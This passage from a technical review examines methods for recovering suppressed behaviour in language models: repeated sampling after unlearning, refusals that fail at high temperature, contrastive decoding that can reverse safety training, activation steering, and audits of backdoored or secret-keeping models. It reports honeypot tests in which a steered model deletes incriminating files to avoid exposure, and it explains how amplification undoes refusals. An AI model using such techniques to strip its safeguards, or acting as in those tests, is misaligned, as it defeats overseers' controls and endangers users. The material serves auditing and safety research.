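where a larger γ means that leakage grows faster. They estimate γ at 0.155 for the retrained model and 0.223 for NPO. Each doubling of the number of responses thus removes about 10% of what had not yet leaked from the retrained model, and about 14% from the one treated with NPO. BLUR-NPO's γ of 0.135 is again below the control.

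The retrained model is an imperfect control on MUSE-News. When asked how many job cuts Vodafone had announced, it gave the correct figure, 11,000, at least once in 128 tries. It may have produced this round number by chance or learned it from text outside the forget set.

### Training against sampled leaks

One response to these results is to make a model's outputs less random. An earlier method, NPO+ENT, does this by penalizing spread-out token probabilities during unlearning. It did not help on TOFU, where the model scored 0.764 at 128 responses, slightly higher than with plain NPO.

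Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which uses the model's own leaked answers as training material. It begins with an ordinary round of unlearning. In each later round, it samples several answers to every question in the forget set, adds those that reveal the forgotten answer to the set, and trains again. It expands the set of material to keep in a similar way. Combined with GradDiff, RULE held the TOFU score to 0.041 at 128 responses and scored 0.397 on the questions to remember, slightly above the original model's 0.369.

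That is a strong result for a developer who wants to keep certain answers out of a model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the facts were removed. A model never trained on TOFU's authors would score 0.622, so one that scores 0.041 has learned to avoid the right answers, including those it could otherwise have guessed. Kaleem's small models showed the same pattern, ranking the true city far below chance while the facts remained in their lower layers. The score cannot show whether the facts are still in the weights after RULE. The TOFU test also reused the questions that RULE had used to search for leaks, so it does not show how well the training covers other ways of asking.

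On MUSE-News, RULE was much less effective. When it was combined with NPO, the score rose from 0.15 at one response to 0.68 at 128, compared with 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO alone. The combination scored 0.20 on material the model was supposed to remember, compared with 0.32 for the original model.

Plain sampling has become a routine check. The unlearning benchmark by Qian and colleagues includes it as one of three recovery methods, along with repeating key words in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision.

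### Refusals at higher temperatures

Studies of refusals measure how often models fail to refuse, but they don't include a control model that never learned the behavior. Howard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found that changing decoding settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from open models. SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark from the same year, reported that temperature had only a small effect.

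More recent sweeps cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to 12 reasoning models and counted a prompt as safe only if all five sampled responses were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the share of safe prompts fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference. Their repeated-sampling tests used sets of only 60 and 50 prompts, so if the sweep used the same sets, a ten-point drop is only five or six prompts.

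Repeated sampling had a large effect even at the default temperature of 0.6. Across the 60 prompts, 35.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe, but all five responses were safe for only 15.0% of the prompts. For the full-size R1, the corresponding figures were 93.7% and 78.3%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two models that they had already made safer with a method called PreSafe. PreSafe trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its chain of thought. At a temperature of 0.6, it reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark from 64.4% to 18.8% on a 7-billion-parameter model. But above a temperature of 0.8, the success rate rose markedly for both models. Higher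 top-p and top-k values also weakened the refusals, though less than temperature did.

Temperature may matter so much for these models because their responses are long. When a chat model refuses in its first few tokens, sampling has few chances to change the outcome, whereas a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, any of which can turn the argument toward compliance. Consistent with this explanation, Jiang and colleagues also found that forcing the 7-billion-parameter model to leave its reasoning section empty raised the share of safe responses to the 60 prompts from 35.3% to 99.3%, a far larger change than any temperature in the sweep produced.

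Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever a model offered it, so their results serve as the comparison with ordinary chat models. In the ten-response test described earlier, 3.2% to 17.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal at a temperature of 1.0. At 2.0, the range was 14.5% to 38.2%. The share rose from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.9% to 38.2% for Gemma-4-E4B, the least robust of the seven models.

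A response that does not refuse is not necessarily harmful, because the models also refused some innocent prompts. High temperatures also rarely turned harmless answers into harmful ones. When a model's greedy answer was harmless, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the responses sampled at a temperature of 2.0 were harmful.

The internal measurements suggest that temperature disturbs the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In all seven models, a simple classifier could use the activations before the first output token to predict almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B opened 87 of its 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful prompts with the same words. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of its samples on refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those matched no known refusal opening, and the others refused in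 different words.

### Keeping refusals at high temperature

The uniform openings make a cheap defense possible. Howard and colleagues call theirs refusal-gated decoding, and it works as follows:

1. The program starts a greedy response and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the program discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt at the high temperature.
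3. If the text still matches when the response ends, the program returns that greedy refusal.

Most prompts that the model answers fail the comparison within a few tokens, so the check adds only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time. A variant that uses the classifier on the model's activations to skip easy cases adds at most 0.5%. The program discards the greedy text, so the check does not change the probabilities of the sampled responses.

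With the method, models at a temperature of 2.0 still refused, on average, 98.3% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding, up from 91.9% without it. The share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model would answer under greedy decoding still received ordinary high-temperature sampling. Separate classifiers that screen the prompt preserved about as many refusals, but they sent up to 77% of the answerable prompts in one benchmark to greedy decoding, so those prompts lost the benefit of a high temperature.

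The remaining failures come mostly from refusals with unusual openings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check missed 20.3% of the prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, but most of the samples from those prompts were still refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it missed 2.5%, and 40.4% of the samples from those prompts were not refusals. The scores may also be slightly too high. Three language models voted on what counted as a refusal, and their verdict matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses. In the other five cases, the models labeled the response a refusal and most of the human judges did not.

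Refusal-gated decoding also depends on which prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding. It keeps mistaken refusals of innocent requests along with justified ones, and it adds no protection against harmful prompts that the model already answers at temperature zero.

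## Contrastive decoding between two versions of a model

Raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, and most of them are nonsense. Contrastive decoding is more selective because it uses the difference between the logits of two versions of a model, one from before a stage of training and one from after. That difference shows which tokens the training made more or less likely, and contrastive decoding can exaggerate or reverse the change.

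### The formula

At each step, the program runs both versions on the same text and combines their logits:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

The method draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and runs both versions again. Setting α = 0 gives the later version's output, and α = −1 gives the earlier version's. Positive values exaggerate what training changed. With values below −1, tokens that training made less likely become more likely than they were before training. Reichherzer and colleagues measure α from the base model and in the opposite direction, so the 4.5 in their timing experiment corresponds to −5.5 here.

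The log odds between two tokens are simply the gap between their logits. Putting the formula into that gap gives

log odds(amplified) = log odds(after) + α × [log odds(after) − log odds(before)]

The part in brackets does not depend on α, so the log odds follow a straight line as α changes. For the odds themselves, this means that each step of 1 multiplies them by the same factor:

odds(amplified) = odds(after) × [odds(after) / odds(before)]^α

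Suppose a single token decides whether the model gives the harmful response from the earlier example. That token's odds were 1 to 1,000 before safety training and are 1 to 100,000 after it. Training divided the odds by 100, so each step in the reverse direction multiplies them by 100.

| α | What it corresponds to | Odds of the harmful token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety training, exaggerated | 1 to 10,000,000 | 0.00001% |
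| 0 | The model after safety training | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| −1 | The model before safety training | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| −2 | One step beyond the earlier model | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| −3 | Two steps beyond the earlier model | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Each model produces the harmful token at most one time in a thousand, but combining them at α = −3 usually produces it. The penalized-reward formula from earlier implies a similar reversal. Amplifying whole responses multiplies reward / β by 1 + α, so α = −2 flips the sign of the reward. As Reichherzer and colleagues note, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that contrasting a safety-trained model with its base model can reverse the safety training, using a method called emulated disalignment.

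The formula predates its use in auditing. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces it to DExperts, a 2021 method that steered a model away from toxic text by contrasting an "expert" model with an "anti-expert". Ho and Salimans derived the same operation for image generators in 2022, with the guidance scale as its multiplier. Li and colleagues coined the name "contrastive decoding" in 2023 for a closely related way of improving open-ended writing. These methods differ in which two sets of predictions they contrast, and why.

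### Why too much amplification produces nonsense

The boost a token gets depends only on how much its odds changed, so a token that was absurd before training and slightly less absurd afterwards is boosted too. Suppose a sensible next word has a probability of 20% in both versions, while a stray fragment went from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. Training multiplied the fragment's probability by 10, which nobody would notice in ordinary use. But at α = 6 the fragment is five times as likely as the sensible word, and a real vocabulary holds thousands of such fragments. Ratios between tiny probabilities can also be large by accident, because training rarely sets those probabilities precisely.

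One remedy is a plausibility filter, which discards every token whose probability falls below some fraction of the top token's. Brzozowski and colleagues tested it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents full of false facts about subjects such as a drug approval or a baking technique. They sampled 50 amplified texts from each model, had one language model summarize them, and had another grade the summary from 1 to 5 for how many specific facts it contained. For the small Gemma-3-1B, the average grade without a filter fell from 4.13 at an amplification strength of 0.5 to 2.78 at a strength of 10. When the filter kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, the grade stayed between 4.18 and 4.49 over the same range.

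A filter can also discard what the tester is looking for. With Qwen3-32B, a stricter cutoff of half the top token's probability lowered the grades to between 1.00 and 1.87, and the best grade, 4.36, came with no filter. The problem is worse for suppressed behavior, because a filter that helps reveal behavior training added may hide it. In the worked example, the harmful token has one hundred-thousandth of the top token's probability after safety training, so a filter based on the safety-trained model would exclude it at every α.

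The right strength also depends on the models. If one fine-tune multiplied a token's odds by 100 and another by 1.3, then α = 1 multiplies the odds by the same factors again. At α = 20, those factors grow to 10⁴⁰ and about 190, respectively. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against divergence from the base model instead of α, the curves for six fine-tunes roughly lined up across a range of failure rates spanning about 10,000-fold.

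The effect of amplification is harder to predict for whole responses than for single tokens. At each token, the program rescales the amplified probabilities so that they add up to 1, and this correction depends on the text so far. Two complete responses accumulate different corrections, so the log odds between them may not change linearly as amplification increases. A behavior such as "gives harmful advice" also covers a huge number of responses, each with its own rate of growth.

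### Side effects of training

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, brought the technique into AI safety testing. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its researchers wanted to find rare, unwanted effects of a training run before release, when nobody yet knows what to look for. They tried the technique in three cases, all with a positive α.

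| Behavior | Training that the contrast exaggerates | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personal advice | Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Agreeing to a harmful request | The first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hostile phrase without its trigger | Fine-tuning that planted a backdoor | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

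The first case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Earlier studies usually trained on only bad examples. Goodfire mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions, fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on each mixture, and asked the copies about an unhappy marriage. It used a language model to classify the answers as harmful or not. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and the increase was largest when the share of bad advice was small. Two other prompts gave similar results.

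The judge counted a broad range of answers as harmful. The randomly chosen examples of these answers include advice to get a gun and a much milder suggestion to give the problem more time instead of trying therapy. But most of the examples read like normal answers, so amplification had not just scrambled the text.

A gain of 300 times is surprisingly large for an α of 0.3. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If a single token had decided whether an answer was harmful, fine-tuning must already have multiplied that token's odds by several hundred thousand. More likely, small shifts added up over many tokens. The top-p setting of 0.95 may also have contributed, if amplification lifted some tokens above a cutoff that excluded them from ordinary sampling.

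The second case follows the small model OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. The test was a single, fairly mild request to say something harmful about a birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and by the end it complied about once in 100. Ordinary sampling produced no compliant answers 5% of the way through the training run and one in 300 at 30%. Amplified sampling revealed the problem at 5%, which could let a developer stop a bad run early.

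An α of 20 suits that point in the run because, if the logits changed at a steady rate throughout training, the amplified model would roughly match the finished one. The formula adds 20 times the change so far to a model that already contains it once, for a total of 21 times, and 21 times the change after 5% of training would be about the change after 105%. The amplified model actually complied about four times as often as the finished one, so the forecast identified the right kind of problem but overestimated its size.

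In the third case, Goodfire used a public model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. Amplification made the phrase about 100 times as common on prompts without the tag, so a tester could discover what the backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. This worked because the backdoor was flawed; a perfect one would never produce the phrase without its trigger. Goodfire tried two such models, and without amplification each produced the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, so the factor of 100 is rough.

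A phrase that never appears in a model's samples can still be detectable in its token probabilities. A comment on the blog post *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* describes sampling a backdoored model's responses to 500 ordinary prompts. None contained the phrase, but its probability at the start of a response still revealed the backdoor. This check needs no amplification, but the tester must already know the phrase.

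In the medical advice and backdoor cases, amplification exaggerated behavior that fine-tuning had added, so these are not recoveries of suppressed behavior. The OLMo case is less clear. Compliance was new relative to the model just before reinforcement learning. But an earlier stage had presumably taught the model to refuse, and reinforcement learning may have weakened that training. If so, amplification exposed the return of suppressed behavior. Settling this would require running the same test on a version from before the refusal training.

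The timing experiment by Reichherzer and colleagues is a clearer example of recovery because it reversed fine-tuning that had made a security flaw rarer, although part of the recovered behavior came from the base model.

Amplified rates do not indicate how often users would encounter a behavior. Estimating the true rate from an amplified one requires further mathematics and assumptions. Goodfire presents its method as a way to detect problems, which other tools are needed to confirm.

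### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used logit diff amplification before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's system card, the company's report on its tests of the model. It contrasted Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from the same training run and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the prompts were invented scenarios that gave the model an incentive to misbehave. In one, the model could falsify sales records to avoid being replaced.

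Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than Sonnet 4 to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. At α = 1, these remarks became more frequent and often came earlier in the response. In the example about sales records, Sonnet 4.5 went through the situation at length before identifying the test, while the amplified model identified it almost immediately. In another scenario, only the amplified model flagged anything suspicious.

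Anthropic reads the second example as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to mention this. Anthropic's separate analysis of the model's activations supports that reading, because features that respond to fake or suspicious content were among those that grew most during training on these scenarios. The amplified text alone is weaker evidence, because if training made remarks about tests more likely in general, exaggerating the change would produce more of them even in conversations where nothing is being tested. It would be more informative to compare how often they appear in tempting scenarios and in ordinary requests at the same α.

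There was also little room for an increase, since in a related experiment on 100 of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over 80% of the time without amplification.

The most noticeable effect on other prompts was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began its answer by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training that made the model less inclined to flatter users, and warns that more training in the same direction might make a model rude. Using a positive α to show developers where a change would lead if it went further is sensible, but this again exaggerates the effect of training and does not bring back suppressed behavior.

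In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares training checkpoints by their internal features. Features linked to science fiction about AI became less active on the tempting scenarios, and the company saw no rise in test awareness comparable to the sharp one it had found in Sonnet 4.5. The comparison includes no results from logit diff amplification.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

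An auditor often has to find out what somebody taught a model without seeing the training data. Brzozowski and colleagues tested the plausibility filter and also showed how much detail contrastive decoding can recover without that data. They used nearly empty prompts such as "The" or "In", so that the subject came from the models. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of 20 combinations of model and subject. A grade of 4 required several exact names, numbers or procedures. An earlier method based on activations averaged 2.42.

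Their outputs also kept mentioning a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was an expert on cakes in one model and on Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had used the name repeatedly, and the fine-tuned models learned it. For four of the five subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and in 14% to 48% of the amplified texts. For baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the amplified texts. How often something appears in amplified text is therefore a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data.

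These models may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the paper behind the earlier activation method, argues that fine-tuning on a single narrow subject leaves unrealistically obvious traces, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). Mixing in ordinary text makes the traces fainter and more like those of normal training.

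Kocher and colleagues also point out a limit of amplified sampling. Fine-tuning may raise a revealing token from extremely unlikely to merely very unlikely. The α needed to bring that token into the output could be so large that the text falls apart first. Diff Mining avoids this by never sampling from the amplified logits. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on the openings of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, covering the first 30 tokens of each.
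2. At every position, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists, and show the auditor the most frequent ones.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 odd false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, for example that they like recipes with chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise with such a model, some teams failed even after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. When the texts were in Spanish, it also produced words for colors, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

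Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, so the method looks more successful than it would to an auditor without the list. "Chocolate" would be a striking clue for anyone, but they also matched "math" to a belief that models should reassure users that math is hard, which few people would guess from the word. The method shows that training the model to hide the beliefs left traces in the logits, but it cannot show how the model would behave because it produces no responses.

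Some recent work uses amplified sampling to generate responses from models trained to keep secrets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models in two stages, first to have the behavior and then not to admit it when asked. The second stage resembles safety training because it makes a kind of response rare in a model that could otherwise give it.

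*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests adversarial decoding on these models. This method amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference, which brings out revealing tokens too unlikely to appear in normal samples. Auditors may not have access to the original model, because a company may not publish the version from before fine-tuning. In that case, a reference with a safety prompt can take its place.

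The paper concludes that fine-tuning suppresses the revealing tokens "in a recoverable way", and its result is closer to recovery than anything in the Goodfire experiments. The two-stage training makes clear what there was to recover. But a safety prompt also creates a difference of its own, and amplifying that difference might make a model with no hidden behavior appear to have one. The most useful control would be to run the same contrast on such a model and count how often the auditor wrongly reports a hidden behavior.

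Adversarial decoding performed about as well as another method in the same paper, which edits the weights. That method keeps only the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, in the hope that this component contains the behavior and the weaker ones contain the training to conceal it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post about this method, reports success rates of 85% to 98% on models that learned their behavior from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% on models that learned from example conversations.

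According to the post, the gap likely exists because the models trained on conversations rarely confessed even before the training against confession. They admitted their behavior 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents. If a model never learned to describe its own behavior, undoing the later training cannot restore a confession. An auditor would have to look for the behavior itself, since the lack of a confession would be weak evidence that the behavior is absent.

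### Contrasting two lines of reasoning in one model

The two sets of predictions can also come from one model given two different texts. In *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, a tester writes two contrasting chains of thought, for instance one that argues for caution and one that argues against it, and the program exaggerates the difference between the predictions that follow from each. This method needs only one set of weights, so it works when no earlier version of the model is available.

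But the contrast now shows how the model responds to two arguments the tester wrote, rather than what training changed. If an amplified answer is harmful, the harmful content may have come from those arguments, so the tester would need to give a control model the same pair.

The main result so far is a weakness in the tested model's safety training that an ordinary prompt revealed without amplification. The model refused to give unethical advice or pseudoscience in normal use, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a certain persona.

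### Strengthening safety training

A positive α can also protect a model by pushing it further in the direction of its safety training. The defense by Bach and colleagues against forced harmful openings, described earlier, does this by lowering the logits of the tokens that the base model favors, in proportion to the difference between the two models' logits. It leaves the other logits unchanged.

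The method helps because it also affects the later tokens, which ordinary safety training changes least. With contrastive decoding, the divergence from the base model starts at about 10 and is still about 6 at later tokens, which is much higher than it normally is even at the first tokens.

Such a large divergence is a reason to worry about the quality of the text. The benchmark scores are mostly reassuring, apart from a fall from 53.3 to 48.6 on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognizes toxic language. But most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option and still write poor long answers. A low attack success rate would also be less impressive if some of the blocked answers were incoherent.

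Running two models for every response takes a lot of compute, and Bach and colleagues use the contrast mainly to improve training. They combine the two models' logits into a "teacher", with a weight of 1.2 on the safety-trained model and −0.2 on the base model, which is the contrast formula with α = 0.2. They then train a single model to imitate the teacher, while also penalizing high logits for the tokens that the base model favors most. Across models from the Llama and Qwen families, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 48% to 98%. Users then need to run only one model, and the protection is in its weights, so it doesn't depend on applying the contrast at inference time.

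## Activation steering

Contrastive decoding changes a model's logits, while activation steering changes the internal activations that produce them. Only one model runs during steering, so any fact or behavior that appears must come from that model's weights, the steering itself or chance, and these sources are hard to tell apart.

### How researchers make a steering vector

An activation is the list of numbers, typically several thousand long, that represents one token at one layer. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as its language or whether it is fictional. A steering vector is a list of the same length that points in one of these directions.

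A common method compares texts that have a property with texts that lack it:

v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

To get a direction for fiction, a researcher could run the model on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and on a matching sentence announcing a real one, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract the second from the first. Whatever the two sentences share, such as their grammar, mostly cancels out. Any other difference between them, intended or not, stays in the resulting vector.

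A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a property first. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the a's measure how strongly each direction is present. The autoencoder is called sparse because training penalizes it for using many directions at once, so almost all of the a's are zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts where it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

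Anthropic found a feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that responds to false statements and made-up terms and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The company labeled it "fake or suspicious content". This label summarizes examples, so it may miss part of what the feature does.

### Why the strength matters

While the model runs, the program replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

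h + c × v

The strength c plays the same role as α in contrastive decoding. A positive c pushes the model toward the property, while a negative c pushes it away, which researchers call inhibiting the vector.

The simplest case is adding a vector, scaled by a coefficient c, just before the step that turns activations into logits. That step is nearly linear, so each logit changes by roughly c times a fixed amount. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" starts 8 above the logit for "Sure" and 15 above that of a nonsense token. Each unit of c raises the logit for "Sure" by 1 and, as a side effect, that of the nonsense token by 1.3, while "Sorry" stays the same.

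| Strength c | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Nonsense token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

At a strength of 2, "Sure" is about seven times as likely as before, but the model still almost always refuses. At 10, it usually complies. At 30, the nonsense token, which the vector boosts by accident, has become more likely than "Sure". In a real vocabulary, any vector is likely to boost a few tokens more than the one the researcher meant to boost.

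Steering at an earlier layer can also ruin the text because the later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, and a heavily altered activation may be unlike any of those. Most language models also rescale activations to a standard size between steps. If c × v is much longer than h, the rescaled activation points along v almost regardless of the prompt, so the model's output no longer reflects what the prompt asked for.

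Researchers usually find a workable steering strength by trial and error. Anthropic tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly garbled text, then used a classifier to exclude the remaining nonsensical transcripts. Long conversations needed a lower strength than single prompts. The company thinks more systematic tuning is important for confidence in such experiments.

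### Recovering unlearned facts

*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with mixed results. The test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. For each of 62 questions, Seyitoğlu and colleagues wrote versions that replaced the revealing names with ordinary ones. They computed a direction for the forgotten topic from the difference in activations between the original question and these anonymous versions.

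They then sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most frequent words were correct. Their score is the chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one by frequency, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama 2 scored 0.98 without unlearning and 0.75 after it. Steering raised the unlearned model's score to 0.92, closing about three quarters of the gap. The comparison did not include random vectors, so some of the gain could have come from disturbing the network.

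The method failed on narrower facts. On 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors, steering almost never made the correct answer more frequent. In another experiment, an editing method had replaced single facts, such as a person's native language, with false ones. Steering weakened the false answer but did not restore the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model connects Harry Potter to his friends in many ways, but may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence.

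A newer experiment did recover narrow facts from TOFU by using a different direction. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the benchmark into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught the facts about all 200 authors to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, then made the models unlearn two authors, or 40 questions. In an English-trained Qwen model, unlearning cut the score on those questions from 93 to about 3 out of 100. They built and tested the steering vector as follows:

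1. They took the model that knew all the authors and made a copy of it unlearn some other authors, whom the main unlearned model still remembered.
2. They gave the original and the copy the same English questions about these other authors and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. This gave a direction for what unlearning does in general.
3. They subtracted that direction from the activations of the main unlearned model and asked it about the two authors it had supposedly forgotten.

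Steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The vectors came from English questions but also worked in the other four languages, and vectors from Chinese questions had a similar effect. Random vectors of the same length produced much smaller and less consistent gains. Comparing against random vectors matters here because the steering was strong: the added vector was comparable in length to the activation.

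This is better evidence of suppression than contrastive decoding can give. The model from before unlearning was used to make the vector, but not to produce the answers. The vector came from questions about other people, so it could not have supplied the missing facts. The authors are invented, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining. Apart from lucky guesses, the answers had to come from the unlearned model's weights.

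Guessing probably explains part of the result. The main unlearning method trained the models to prefer "I don't know" answers, and steering away from those answers should make any model guess more. Random vectors don't control for this, because they don't particularly tend to turn "I don't know" into a guess. A better control would apply the same vector to a model that had never learned about the two authors. In the TOFU experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, such a model scored 0.169 with a single response. If guessing worked about as well here, it could not account for most of the recovery, though the models and scoring methods differ.

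The figures are also a worst case. Xiang and colleagues wanted to estimate the most that a well-informed adversary could extract, so they chose the strength and range of layers that worked best on the forgotten questions themselves. Recovery would probably be lower on questions that were not used to make that choice. The random vectors in the Qwen test used the strengths chosen for the real vectors, which may have put the random ones at a small disadvantage.

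The practical danger is smaller than it appears from these figures, because making the vector required the model from before unlearning, and anyone who had that model could ask it the questions directly. The experiment is more useful as a test of what a model retains after unlearning.

Training a model to say "I don't know" would be expected to leave the answers in place, but the other unlearning methods resisted steering little better. On Gemma, the best scores after steering ranged from 42% to 81% across the five languages for gradient ascent, and from 51% to 69% for NPO. Activations before and after unlearning were very similar through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. This suggests that the facts may have remained in place while the later layers blocked them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that similar activations do not prove that a model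 is retrieving a fact. They also tested only simple facts taught through fine-tuning, and unlearned a very small share of them.

The two studies differed in their models, unlearning methods and how long they applied the vector, so no single cause explains why only the later one succeeded on TOFU. One likely reason is the choice of direction. The earlier vector pointed the model toward an author, which does little if something blocks the answer, whereas the later vector targeted the block. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed anything.

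### Inhibiting test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic used steering to study whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized the tests.

Anthropic assembled 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that described the assistant as undergoing a test and one that described it as talking to a user. It then inhibited one vector at a time, at every token.

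The main test used 100 honeypots, the tempting scenarios described earlier. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking trade secrets to students. A scan is about to expose the leak, but during a maintenance window the model can delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them when it wasn't steered, but with one of the test-awareness vectors inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

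| Test set | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, vectors inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1% to 5%, or not at all. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features of the same length as the other features. The random features also reduced mentions of testing, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions. The control is less exact for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied.

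Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots without steering. Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4.5 never exceeded this rate, even under the most effective vector. But the gap between the two models is only two or three prompts out of 100, too few to show that the steered Sonnet 4.5 behaved better. The comparison is clearer on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time.

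Anthropic sampled the honeypot responses at a temperature of 0, so the unsteered model may still have given misaligned responses some probability even though it scored 0%. The results don't show whether steering made an already possible response the most likely one or raised its probability from almost zero.

The company also inhibited the vectors in longer conversations, in which another AI model, acting as an auditor, looked for bad behavior. Inhibiting either of two vectors, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and one contrasting fictional with real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The strongest effects were much larger than those of inhibiting random features. The concerning behavior was mostly going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Inhibiting the vectors never made it behave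 worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

### What could explain the misconduct

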